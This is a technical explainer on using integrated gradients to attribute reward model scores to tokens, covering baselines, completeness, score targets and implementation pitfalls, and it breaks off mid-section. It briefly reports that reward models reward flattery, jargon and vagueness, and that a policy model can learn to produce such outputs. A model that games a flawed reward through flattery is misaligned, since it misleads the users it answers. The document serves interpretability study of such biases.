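# Choosing baselines and paths when integrated gradients is used to explain reward model scores

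## Reward models and integrated gradients: what is being computed

Integrated gradients (IG) divides the output of a neural network among the parts of its input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method and applied it to image, text and chemistry models. A reward model is a language model retrained on human or AI preferences to give a prompt and response a single number, the reward score. Applied to a reward model, IG gives each token of the text (a word or a piece of one) a signed number, its attribution. The attribution is the token's share of the difference between the reward score of the text under study and that of a reference input, the baseline. Changing the baseline therefore changes the attributions, sometimes including their signs.

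### How a reward model arrives at its score

Reward models became widely known through InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors, collected their rankings of model outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and trained a reward model to predict which output the contractors would prefer. They then trained the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. If the reward model mistakenly gives high scores to some kinds of output, the language model can therefore learn to produce them.

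The training data consist of preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The usual training objective comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives step by step. Give each response a positive strength $p$, and let the chance that a judge prefers the chosen response be $p_c/(p_c+p_r)$. Write each strength as $p=e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward score, and divide top and bottom by $e^{r_c}$. The result is

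$$P(\text{chosen preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_c-r_r)}} = \sigma(r_c-r_r),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $r_c-r_r$ is the margin. The Bradley-Terry loss is $-\log\sigma(r_c-r_r)$. At a margin of 0 the probability is 0.5 and the loss 0.69. At a margin of 2 they are 0.88 and 0.13, and at −2, where the model has the pair the wrong way round, 0.12 and 2.13. Training lowers the average loss, so it pushes margins up, hardest on the pairs in the wrong order. Only the margin enters the loss. Adding 10 to every reward score would change nothing, and for that reason a reward score has no natural zero.

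Most reward models start from a decoder-style language model, which processes text from left to right. At each position it computes a vector, the hidden state, that depends on the token there and on the tokens before it. Only the last position has the whole response behind it. An ordinary language model turns hidden states into predictions over its vocabulary. As Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, describes, a reward model has a scalar head in place of that output layer, a single weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$:

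$$r = w^{\top}h_{\text{last}} + b.$$

In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, one of the two reward models that Nadaf studied, $h_{\text{last}}$ is a vector of 4,096 numbers produced after 32 layers. The two smaller reward models in *CRISP* (2026), built on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, have the same form of head, with an unbounded score. "Last" refers to the last token that is not padding, the filler that makes sequences in a batch equal in length. Lambert's sample code finds this position from the attention mask, a row of ones and zeros that distinguishes real tokens from padding.

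A standard reward model gives a meaningful score only at the last position of a response, because the loss trains only that output. Applying the head at earlier positions therefore does not show how the score rises and falls through the response. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) measured how often the outputs at different positions rank a preference pair correctly. For a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 92.6% at the final token and 51.1% halfway through, which is close to chance. Across six Qwen3 sizes, halfway accuracy ranged from 48.0% to 60.1%. Extra loss terms raised it to as much as 88.9%, but adding them means training a different reward model, which does not help explain an existing one.

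### Why ask which tokens raised a score

One reason to explain a reward model's scores is the suspicion that it favors traits people don't. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to exaggerate one trait at a time: length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They ran the pairs through four reward models and three language model judges. Across all traits, the models' preference went against the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For the reward models, disagreement passed 50% on jargon and vagueness and was lowest, about 15%, on list structure. The presence of a trait correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and at −0.12 with human choices.

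These are averages over many pairs, but a reviewer often wants to explain a surprisingly high score for one response. One of the flattering rewrites, an answer about the benefits of exercise, opens with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" Attributions could indicate whether those opening tokens or the health facts account for much of the score. Length is harder to detect this way because no single token represents it. A bias toward long answers might appear only as small positive attributions spread over many unremarkable tokens.

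Fixing one such bias can leave others in place. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that reward models typically rely on several of these traits at once, and identifies flattery and expressed confidence as the most likely to replace length when developers suppress it.

The other reason to compute attributions is to use them in training. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) starts with process reward models, which score a solution step by step, and uses attributions to spread each step's score over its tokens. *Grad2Reward* (2026) applies a similar idea to the verdict of an AI judge. Both rely on a single-gradient estimate, which is related to IG but takes less compute.

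### Embeddings, gradients and the path between two inputs

Tokens are discrete, so a reward score has no derivative with respect to a token. But a language model first looks up each token's embedding, a vector of fixed length, in a table, and everything after that is arithmetic on numbers that can vary smoothly. The gradient of the reward score is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each number in each embedding. Each derivative is the rate at which the score changes when that number moves a little and the rest stay fixed. A response of 200 tokens with 4,096 numbers per embedding has 819,200 derivatives, and one backward pass through the network computes them all.

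A gradient measures only how the score responds to small changes around the input. A token can matter a great deal and still have a gradient near zero if the score has levelled off near the input (saturation). IG addresses this by accumulating gradients along the path from the baseline to the input.

Write $E$ for the embeddings of the input, $B$ for those of the baseline, and $R$ for the reward score as a function of embeddings. The default path is the straight line $B+\alpha(E-B)$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1. For dimension $k$ of token $i$, the definition of Sundararajan and colleagues becomes

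$$\mathrm{IG}_{i,k} = (e_{i,k}-b_{i,k})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial R\big(B+\alpha(E-B)\big)}{\partial e_{i,k}}\,d\alpha .$$

The attribution for each embedding coordinate is its change from baseline to input, multiplied by the average gradient of the reward with respect to that coordinate along the path. All token embeddings move together. At $\alpha=0.5$, each one is halfway between its baseline value and its real one, at a point that usually doesn't correspond to any token in the vocabulary.

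No one can solve this integral exactly for a real network, so in practice a sum over $m$ steps replaces it:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{i,k} \approx (e_{i,k}-b_{i,k})\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{s=1}^{m}\frac{\partial R\big(B+\tfrac{s}{m}(E-B)\big)}{\partial e_{i,k}} .$$

Each step requires a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues, whose models did not include a reward model, found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5% of the integral on most of them, but used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation system.

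With $m=1$, the sum reduces to the gradient at the input times the difference between the input and the baseline. Wu and colleagues' estimate is the same expression, which they derive by approximating the effect of replacing token $i$ with a padding token. The extra steps seem to help. *GrAInS* (2025) compared IG with plain gradients on text and vision-language models and found IG more reliable. That work concerned steering generative models, so it is only indirect evidence for reward scores.

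### From embedding dimensions to one number per token

The formula yields thousands of contributions per token, and a reader wants one. The standard step is to add them up:

$$A_i = \sum_k \mathrm{IG}_{i,k}.$$

*Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) sums integrated gradients over each token's embedding dimensions to get the token's attribution $A_i$, with a padding embedding as the baseline. The $A_i$ of all tokens add up to the score of the input minus the score of the baseline, a property called completeness. The sum also does not depend on the coordinate system of the embedding space, which matters because single embedding dimensions rarely have a meaning that a reader could use.

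Some heatmaps show the norm (length) of a token's vector of contributions instead of the sum. The norm is never negative, so it can't show whether a token raised or lowered the score. Suppose one token has three dimensions with contributions 0.9, −0.7 and 0.1, and a second has −0.9, 0.7 and −0.1. Their sums are 0.3 and −0.3, so the first token raised the score, the second lowered it, and the two effects cancel. Both norms are about 1.14, which makes the tokens look equally important, and the norms' total of about 2.29 doesn't match any difference in score.

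Taking the absolute value of $A_i$ after summing is milder, but it also loses the sign. Wu and colleagues compared absolute and signed attributions as ways to divide a step's score among its tokens during training. Absolute attributions gave an average of 53.8% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 52.6% for signed attributions and 50.6% with no division among tokens. This is poor evidence for unsigned heatmaps, because the step's score already supplies the sign in their training scheme. They also suspect that an imbalance between positive and negative terms hurt the signed version.

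### A two-token example by hand

Take a response of two tokens whose embeddings are single numbers, $u=2$ and $v=1$, and let the reward score be

$$R(u,v)=3uv-4v^2+0.5 .$$

The first term rewards the two tokens jointly and the second penalises the second token. With the baseline at $u=0$, $v=0$, the input scores $6-4+0.5=2.5$ and the baseline 0.5, so there are 2.0 points to divide. The gradients are $\partial R/\partial u=3v$ and $\partial R/\partial v=3u-8v$. Four steps along the straight path give:

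| $\alpha$ | $u$ | $v$ | $R$ | $\partial R/\partial u$ | $\partial R/\partial v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 1.50 | −1.0 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.625 | 2.25 | −1.5 |
| 1.00 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 2.500 | 3.00 | −2.0 |

The average gradients are 1.875 and −1.25. Multiplying them by the distances 2 and 1 gives attributions of 3.75 and −1.25. These sum to 2.5, but the true difference is 2.0, because four steps are too few. With twenty steps the sum is 2.10, and with a hundred it is 2.02.

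On the path, $u=2\alpha$ and $v=\alpha$, so the gradients are $3\alpha$ and $-2\alpha$, which average 1.5 and −1. The exact attributions are therefore 3 and −1, which sum to 2.0 as they should. The single-gradient estimate gives $2\times3=6$ and $1\times(-2)=-2$. These have the correct signs and order but are twice the correct size.

If the first token stays fixed at 2 and only the second varies, the baseline is $u=2$, $v=0$. This baseline also scores 0.5, so the attributions again sum to 2.0. The first token does not change, so its attribution is zero. The gradient for the second token is $6-8\alpha$, which averages 2 along the path, so its attribution is +2, compared with −1 in the previous calculation.

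Both figures are correct. In the first comparison, the two tokens split the 6 points of the joint term evenly, and the second token also gets the whole penalty of 4. In the second comparison, the first token is already in place, so the second gets all 6 points minus the same penalty. Setting the second token to its baseline value would therefore lower the score by 2, even though its attribution in the first comparison is −1. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show the same dependence on the baseline with the simpler function $x_1x_2$, where a change of baseline moves the shares from (½, ½) to (0, 1).

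### The choices, in order

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for anyone who reports attributions. For IG on a reward model, five decisions determine the attribution values, and it makes sense to take them in this order because the later ones depend on the earlier ones.

1. Which score to explain: the raw reward score, the margin of a preference pair, or the Bradley-Terry probability. Their gradients differ. At a margin of 5 the probability curve has a slope of only 0.007, so even a token with a strong pull on the margin barely moves the probability there.
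2. Which positions to vary. Holding the prompt fixed and varying the response is the natural choice when the question is about the response, and every fixed position then gets zero. The markers of the chat format need a decision of their own, and so does the final token, because the head reads the score there.
3. Which baseline to start from: a filler baseline, in which padding, mask, zero or average embeddings stand in for the response tokens; an empty response; or the rejected response of the pair.
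4. Which path to follow from the baseline to the input, a straight line between the embeddings or some other route.
5. How many steps to take along it.

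## What the attributions add up to, and what that guarantees

IG guarantees completeness whichever options a reviewer picks from that list. This is easy to prove and useful for catching bugs. It is less informative for a reward model than for a classifier, partly because a reward score has no natural zero.

### The proof

Fix a baseline $B$ and an input $E$, and treat the reward score along the straight path as a function of $\alpha$ alone:

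$$g(\alpha)=R\big(B+\alpha(E-B)\big).$$

Then $g(0)$ is the baseline's score and $g(1)$ the input's. As $\alpha$ grows, each embedding coordinate moves at the constant speed $e_{i,k}-b_{i,k}$, so the chain rule gives

$$g'(\alpha)=\sum_{i,k}(e_{i,k}-b_{i,k})\,\frac{\partial R\big(B+\alpha(E-B)\big)}{\partial e_{i,k}} .$$

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of $g'$ from 0 to 1 equals the total rise in $g$. Taking the integral inside the sum turns each term into the definition of $\mathrm{IG}_{i,k}$:

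$$R(E)-R(B)=\int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\,d\alpha=\sum_{i,k}\mathrm{IG}_{i,k}=\sum_i A_i .$$

In the two-token example, $g(\alpha)=2\alpha^2+0.5$. Its slope is $4\alpha$, which integrates to 2, the sum of the attributions 3 and −1.

Sundararajan and colleagues require the network to be continuous and its partial derivatives to be integrable. A Llama-type reward model meets these conditions because its operations are smooth. The argument also works for a curved path, which changes how the total is divided among the tokens but not the total itself. A sum over finitely many steps differs from the total by an amount called the completeness gap. A large gap means the sum uses too few steps or the code has a bug, such as using a different baseline from the one whose score the reviewer recorded.

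### Three totals for one response

In an invented example, a response scores 2.4, a filler baseline of the same length scores 0.9, the empty response scores −1.1, and the rejected response from the same pair scores 1.6.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Total of the attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Filler | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Empty response | −1.1 | 3.5 |
| Rejected response | 1.6 | 0.8 |

None of the totals is 2.4. If the rejected response had scored 3.0, the attributions would add up to −0.6, a deficit relative to the rejected response.

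Percentages are especially easy to misread because the total depends on the baseline. If a flattering opening phrase has an attribution of 0.6, that is 40% of the total with the filler baseline, 17% with the empty response and 75% with the rejected response. In practice the 0.6 would change too. Many heatmaps make this worse by scaling the colors to the largest attribution, so a total of 0.8 and a total of 3.5 can look alike. Printing the two endpoint scores next to the heatmap avoids the problem.

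### Why a baseline score near zero means nothing here

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that scores close to zero. The attributions then add up to nearly the model's output, and a reader can ignore the baseline. This let them report, in their chemistry example, that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs −3%. They defined IG for networks with outputs between 0 and 1, where zero has a clear meaning. They also wanted the baseline to contain no signal. For a classifier, the same baseline often meets both requirements. A black image, for example, shows no object and scores near zero for any particular object.

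For a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, the first requirement has no content. The previous section noted that adding 10 to every reward score changes nothing. In fact the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out. Let $x$ be the prompt and $y$ a response, and define $r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+C(x)$ for any function $C$. Then

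$$r'(x,y_c)-r'(x,y_r)=r(x,y_c)+C(x)-r(x,y_r)-C(x)=r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r).$$

Every margin stays the same, and so does the loss. This also holds when annotators rank more than two responses, because a factor of $e^{C(x)}$ cancels from every term of the ranking probability, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves.

So the preference data can't distinguish the model in the example from one that scores the same four texts 1.5, 0, −2.0 and 0.7. The second model gives the filler baseline a score of zero, but that doesn't make the baseline any more neutral, and the attribution totals are still 1.5, 3.5 and 0.8.

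*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that completeness without a baseline, which would require the attributions to sum to the raw score, leads to a contradiction. For example, if a model outputs 10 for every text, no token affects the score and every attribution should be zero, but the attributions would have to sum to 10.

Some training methods do fix where zero falls. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to combine several reward models by taking the median or minimum of their scores, which is meaningless if each model has its own arbitrary $C(x)$. They added a small penalty on the square of $r(x,y_c)+r(x,y_r)$, which pulls the two scores of a pair toward opposite sides of zero. Zero is then roughly the midpoint of a typical pair for that prompt, so a baseline that scores zero is as good as an ordinary response and doesn't represent an absence of signal. Models trained on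 ratings of single responses, such as toxicity labels, don't have an arbitrary $C(x)$.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, give zero a more useful meaning. Their annotators can reject all the responses on offer, and the model treats this outside option as a competitor with a fixed score of zero. With $J$ responses, the probability of choosing response $i$ is

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{J}e^{r_j}} .$$

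The score of a response is then the log-odds that an annotator would pick it rather than reject every response. A score of 2.4 means odds of about 11 to 1. Zero is the threshold of acceptability for that prompt, so it makes sense to ask which tokens raise a response above it. But a baseline that scores zero would have to be a borderline response, while a row of padding tokens presumably scores far below zero. The two parts of the original advice, a score near zero and no signal, therefore lead to different baselines.

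This zero also shifts when the training data is rebalanced, as Rho and Lee show. If annotators reject everything in 40% of cases and a developer resamples the data to bring that down to 20%, every response's score rises by $\log(0.8/0.6)-\log(0.2/0.4)\approx 0.98$.

Under Bradley-Terry, zero has no special meaning, but one point is one unit of log-odds, so a margin of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 2.2 to 1. Not every reward model outputs scores on that scale. Nadaf measured average absolute margins of 4.5 to 9.4 points in Skywork and 0.02 to 0.10 in ArmoRM, a model that combines 19 separate objectives. Comparing attributions in points between those two models isn't meaningful.

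### Why the prompt should stay fixed

The arbitrary constant also affects the attributions themselves, but only those of prompt tokens. IG is linear, so adding $C(x)$ to the score adds the attributions of $C$ to the existing ones. Since $C$ does not depend on the response, its gradient with respect to every response token is zero, and it adds nothing to those tokens' attributions. The extra attributions on the prompt tokens sum to $C$ at the real prompt minus $C$ at the baseline prompt.

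Suppose the prompt is one token with embedding $p=1$ and the response is one token with embedding $u=2$. One reward model computes $pu$ and another computes $pu+5p$. The two models give the same margin between any two responses to the same prompt, so no preference data could distinguish them. With a baseline of $p=0$, $u=0$, each token gets an attribution of 1 under the first model. Under the second, the response token gets 1 and the prompt token gets 6. If the prompt stays at $p=1$ along the whole path, the response token gets 2 and the prompt token gets 0 under both models.

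A claim such as "the prompt accounts for most of the score" may thus reflect an offset that no annotator's choice influenced. Holding the prompt fixed removes this offset. If the question is about the prompt, a reviewer can explain the margin and change the prompt in both texts at once, so that $C(x)$ cancels at every point on the path.

Image classifiers have a worse version of the same problem. A classifier computes one raw score (logit) per class, and the softmax function converts these into probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observe that adding the same function $g$ of the image to every logit can change each logit's gradient arbitrarily while leaving the probabilities and the loss unchanged. Because $g$ can depend on every pixel, it can alter any part of a heatmap. A reward model compares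 two different responses to the same prompt, so an offset that cancels for every possible pair can depend only on the prompt and cannot change the response tokens' attributions.

The effect is easy to produce on purpose. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) altered VGG19, a standard image classifier, without changing its final outputs. This changed the logit-based heatmaps, which should have located a soccer ball, but not the probability-based ones.

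### Raw score, margin or probability

As long as the rejected response stays fixed, its score is a constant, so the margin and the raw score have the same gradients with respect to the chosen response. The chosen response's tokens therefore get the same attributions whether the margin or the raw score is explained.

The two targets differ when both responses vary. Suppose each response starts from its own filler baseline, and the rejected response's filler scores 0.7. The chosen response's tokens still sum to 1.5. The rejected response's tokens enter with a minus sign and sum to −0.9, so the total is 0.6, while the margin is 0.8. The missing 0.2 is the difference between the two fillers' scores, which could come from a difference in length alone.

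The sigmoid of the margin, which is the Bradley-Terry probability $P$, changes the attributions even when only one response varies. Writing $m$ for the margin, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial e_{i,k}}=P(1-P)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial e_{i,k}} .$$

The factor $P(1-P)$ is 0.25 at a margin of 0 and shrinks in both directions, so gradients count the most where the path passes through a near tie between the two responses. In the running example with the filler baseline, the margin over the rejected response rises from −0.7 to 0.8 and the probability rises from 0.33 to 0.69. The token attributions for the probability therefore sum to 0.36, instead of the 1.5 they sum to for the margin.

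Because the factor varies along the path, it can change how the tokens rank by attribution, not just rescale the heatmap. Suppose one token raises the margin from 0 to 2 early in the path and another raises it from 2 to 5 later. Their attributions are 2 and 3 for the margin, but 0.38 and 0.11 for the probability. The second token raises the margin more, but the probability is already 0.88 by then and has little room to rise.

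Papers on classifiers give conflicting advice about whether to explain the logit or the probability. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which presents the attribution method DeepLIFT, recommends the logit. In its example, the output is the sigmoid of the sum of two inputs. When the first input alone raises the output from 0.5 to nearly 1, it gets a contribution of 0.5. When both inputs are very large, each gets 0.25, even though the first now adds more to the logit than before. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two training runs could yield models with the same outputs near an input but very different logit gradients, which favors explaining the probability.

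For a preference pair, the margin avoids both objections because the arbitrary offset cancels and the sigmoid has not yet compressed anything. Shrikumar and colleagues get nearly the same quantity for classifiers by subtracting the mean contribution over all classes. Applied to the two scores of a pair, their correction gives $r_c-\tfrac12(r_c+r_r)$, which is half the margin. The raw score works equally well when the prompt is fixed and only one response varies. The probability is the right target only if the question is about the probability, such as why a close call went one way.

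### What a correct total leaves open

Completeness constrains only the sum. A method that gave the whole 1.5 to the first token of every response would satisfy it perfectly.

Sensible methods disagree too. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with a baseline of 0 for both inputs and actual values of 1 and 3. IG assigns the entire rise of 1 to $x_1$ because it is always the smaller input on the straight path. The Shapley-Shubik method switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages over the possible orders, which gives ½ to each. Both answers are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between them "somewhat subjective".

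Completeness also doesn't show how the score would change if one token were removed, as the second token in the two-token example showed. A reader who expects it to is probably thinking of sensitivity-$n$, the property that for any $n$ features, the attributions sum to the change in output from removing those features. Completeness covers only the case in which all the features are removed at once. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) notes that no method satisfies sensitivity-$n$ exactly for every $n$, so evaluators instead measure how well the summed attributions correlate with the change in output. With text, "removing" is ambiguous, because deleting a token also shifts the position of everything after it.

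The sum can also hide large terms that cancel. A total of 0.8 might consist of +0.9 and −0.1, or of +6.3 and −5.5. In the second case, a token with an attribution of 2.0 is 250% of the total, and a small relative error in the large terms could reverse the overall sign. Reporting the positive and negative sums separately shows when this happens and takes little extra work.

### An exact decomposition that failed a causal test

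Nadaf's *reward-lens* contains the most direct evidence from reward models that an exact sum can mislead. It divides the score among parts of the network, not tokens. The final hidden state is a running total to which each layer adds the outputs of an attention block and an MLP block, so the score splits into one term per block:

$$r=w^{\top}h_{\text{embed}}+\sum_{\ell}\big(w^{\top}\text{attn}_\ell+w^{\top}\text{mlp}_\ell\big)+b .$$

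For Skywork this is exact by construction. (For ArmoRM the library by default uses the average of the 19 objectives' directions as $w$, which is an approximation.)

Nadaf then used activation patching to test whether blocks with large terms also have a large causal effect on the score. This method runs the model on the preferred response, replaces one block's activations with those from the other response, and records the change in score. With 32 layers there are 64 blocks to patch. Nadaf ranked the blocks once by the size of their term and once by the size of their patching effect, then correlated the two rankings. The mean correlation was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM.

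On the helpfulness pair, Skywork's three largest terms came from the last three MLP blocks (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points). The largest patching effects came from the first two MLP blocks (30.31 and 11.53) and the first attention block (6.09). Nadaf's explanation is that other pathways can compensate for a late block, but nothing downstream can repair damage to an early one.

Each mean averages only three correlations, one per preference pair: −0.445, −0.255 and −0.067 for Skywork, and −0.282, +0.125 and +0.075 for ArmoRM. On ArmoRM's correctness pair, the Pearson correlation is +0.42 but the rank correlation is +0.125, so a few extreme blocks have a lot of influence on the Pearson value.

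The figures also may not apply to IG, because a block's term counts only what the block adds directly to the final hidden state. An early block works mostly by changing what later blocks compute, and the decomposition assigns that effect to the later blocks. IG's gradients run through the whole network, so they include these indirect effects. The experiment shows that exact additivity does not imply causal importance, but it does not estimate how well IG would do on the same test.

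### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) raise a more general objection in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They prove that any complete and linear attribution method, including IG, can fail to beat random guessing when used to infer how a model behaves. The theorem requires a moderately rich class of models, a condition neural networks easily meet. It concerns behavior in a neighborhood of the input that excludes the baseline.

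One coordinate is enough to see the idea. Let the baseline be $u=0$ and the input $u=1$, and compare two reward functions:

$$R_1(u)=1.5u,\qquad R_2(u)=6u-4.5u^2 .$$

$R_1$ and $R_2$ both rise from 0 to 1.5, so completeness forces an attribution of 1.5 for each. But at the input, $R_1$ has a slope of 1.5 and $R_2$ has a slope of −3. A developer who reads +1.5 as "a little more of this would raise the score" is therefore right about $R_1$ but wrong about $R_2$. In a rich enough class of models, a model's behavior near the input does not constrain its behavior farther away, and a complete method has to account for both.

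Defenders of IG can reply that the theorem describes a worst case and does not show that attributions mislead for a particular trained reward model. This seems right, but the case for IG then has to rest on tests of actual reward models, because the axioms alone are not enough.

They can also reply that the theorem is about a different question from theirs. Someone who wants to know why a response outscored the rejected one is asking about the difference between two texts, and the rejected response is the baseline. This reply fully justifies the total attribution but only partly justifies how it is divided, because the division depends on scores at blended embeddings between the two texts, which are not part of the question.

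Linear models are an exception to the theorem. If the score were linear in the embeddings, each coordinate's contribution would be its weight times its change from the baseline, and the weight would describe the model's behavior everywhere. Nadaf found that adding a vector for a concept such as agreement or hedging to Skywork's hidden state changed the score in almost a straight line. For all six concepts, the slope was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine between the concept vector and $w$, which is what one would expect if the vector was added just before the scalar head, where the model is linear by design. IG starts from the embeddings, before all 32 layers, so this result may not be evidence that the score is nearly linear in IG's inputs.

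A separate theorem limits what attributions from one reward model can show about the preferences behind it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are correlated. ("Complete" here describes a ranking, not a sum.) The proof relies on there being equally good models that rank the features differently. Reward models with similar accuracy do differ, at least in their scores. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task and model size, varying only the random seeds. On the two tasks with preference data, the standard deviation of the models' accuracy was below one percentage point, yet two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Conclusions about the annotators' preferences should therefore be based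 on attributions from several reward models.

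## Using padding, mask, zero or average embeddings as the baseline

A filler baseline replaces every token embedding in the response with the same uninformative embedding. Filler baselines are easy to build because they need no second response, but language models have no standard embedding for missing content. Researchers have used zeros, padding tokens, mask tokens and the average embedding of the vocabulary, and have found conflicting results about which works best.

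### Building the baseline

For a decoder-style reward model, the procedure has five steps.

1. Format the prompt and response with the reward model's own chat template, convert the text to token IDs (the integers that stand for tokens), and note which positions hold the response.
2. Look up the embeddings $E$, copy them to $B$, and overwrite only the response positions in $B$ with the filler. The prompt, the template markers and the final token, where the head reads the score, stay as they are.
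3. Use the same attention mask at every step of the path, with a one at every position, fillers included.
4. Score $E$ and $B$ by passing in embeddings, exactly as on the path. Check that $E$ gets the same score as the original text does when passed in as token IDs.
5. Run IG and compare the sum of the attributions with $R(E)-R(B)$.

Step 2 has a precedent in the original IG paper, where Sundararajan and colleagues set all embeddings in their translation system to zero except those of the start and end markers. In a chat template, these markers show where the response begins and ends. If the final token changed too, the head would compute the baseline's score at a filler position, and the end-of-turn marker could receive a large attribution even though it is the same in every response. Holding the marker fixed gives it an attribution of zero. When a length limit has cut a response short,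 the last token may be an ordinary word, which then also gets an attribution of zero.

Step 3 matters because a zero in the attention mask stops other positions from attending to that position. Library code often builds the mask by putting a zero at every padding token, which in a padding baseline means the whole response. If that mask applied along the entire path, the response could not affect the score and all its tokens would get zero attribution. If it applied only to the baseline, the two endpoint scores would come from different functions and the attributions would not add up to the difference between them.

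The model ignores padding only because the attention mask excludes it. If the mask is set to one at a padding position, the model processes the padding embedding like any other. This weakens one argument in the conference version of the P2T paper by Wu and colleagues, which recommends padding as a baseline partly because many implementations mask it out, so that the model treats the position as inert. The October 2026 version drops this argument.

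### Which position the head reads

Many open reward models run as single-output classifiers in Hugging Face's transformers library. The library's shared classification code, in *modeling layers*, applies the head at every position and then selects one result. When given token IDs, it selects the result at the rightmost token that is not padding.

Suppose a text has 30 prompt and template tokens, 100 response tokens and one end-of-turn marker, so the head should read position 131. A reviewer builds the baseline by changing the 100 response IDs to the padding ID, which leaves the rightmost non-padding token at 131. If the reviewer had also changed the marker, the code would select position 30. In a decoder, the hidden state at that position doesn't depend on later tokens, so the padding would have no effect. The baseline score would be that of the bare prompt, read at a position where the head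 never learned to give a score.

Older versions of the library read the wrong position even when the marker stays. They counted the non-padding tokens and used that count as the position to read, which in this example is 31, the first filler. The change *Fix how we compute the final non-padding token for ForSequenceClassification models* replaced this rule across the library's classifiers, except in one biomedical model, where it remained until *Fix left-padding token selection in BioGptForSequenceClassification*. According to the description of that later change, the old rule gave wrong outputs without an error message when padding was on the left. Anyone using an old installation, or code copied from one, should check which rule it uses.

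In Qwen-based models, as Wu and colleagues point out, the padding token also marks document boundaries in pretraining. In a related problem, Hugging Face's text-generation code issued false padding warnings for Qwen3, in which token 151643 has both roles. The correction, *Fix false positive right-padding warning for decoder-only models in pipeline*, checks the attention mask when one is available. In a reward model, if the response's real final token has the same ID as padding, a search for the last non-padding token skips it and reads the token before. The correct position is the one the head used in training, even if that position resulted from the same error.

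IG passes in embeddings, so the code has no token IDs to search for padding. Code that falls back on the last position is right for an unpadded text but wrong for one with padding on the right. All the inputs on an IG path have the same length, so a reviewer can avoid real padding by processing one response at a time, with the steps of the path as the batch. The Hugging Face code raises an error for batches larger than one if the model's configuration defines no padding token. Defining one removes the error, but it also makes any later call that uses token IDs search for padding. The comparison in step 4 should reveal any mismatch between the results from embeddings and those from token IDs.

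### What each filler stands for

**Zero.** Sundararajan and colleagues recommended the all-zero embedding for text, while acknowledging that it is not a valid input to a text network. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding represents the extreme case of an unimportant word. Their text models were a convolutional question classifier and an LSTM translation system. The argument is weaker for a Llama-type transformer because it rescales each embedding to a standard size before the first attention block. This rescaling can also make gradients very steep near zero, which affects the number of steps needed. An embedding of exactly zero stays zero after rescaling. If the layer has no bias terms, later tokens receive no information from that position in the first block, although it still receives some of their attention weight. After that block,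 the position holds information copied from the prompt.

The padding embedding is a row of the embedding table, but what it represents depends on the model's training. In a Qwen-based model, a padding baseline looks like a long run of document boundaries. If a model's padding row was never trained, it keeps its initial values, which may be zeros or random numbers. A reviewer can check this by printing the row's norm and its nearest neighbors in the table.

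Encoder models such as BERT learn to predict the words hidden by mask tokens, so a mask baseline is closer to an unknown word than to no word. Reward models are usually built from autoregressive language models, which generally have no mask token.

When the baseline is the vocabulary's average embedding, subtracting it from a token's embedding leaves what distinguishes that token from a typical one. No real token has this average embedding, and an unweighted average gives a rare word fragment as much weight as "the".

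Whichever filler a reviewer picks, tokens whose embeddings are close to it get small attributions. The earlier two-token example, with reward $R(u,v)=3uv-4v^2+0.5$ and input $u=2$, $v=1$, shows the extreme case. With a filler of 0, the attributions were 3 and −1. With a filler of 1, the baseline scores −0.5 and the attributions sum to 3. The second token already equals the filler, so it does not change along the path and gets 0, while the first gets all 3 points. The heatmap therefore no longer shows the penalty on the second token, although the reward function is the same.

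### The case for mask tokens in encoder models

This kind of blind spot is the main argument for using the mask token as the baseline. According to *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023), the padding embedding is untrained and could lie very close to a meaningful word. The mask embedding is trained to replace random words, so it should be about equally close to all of them.

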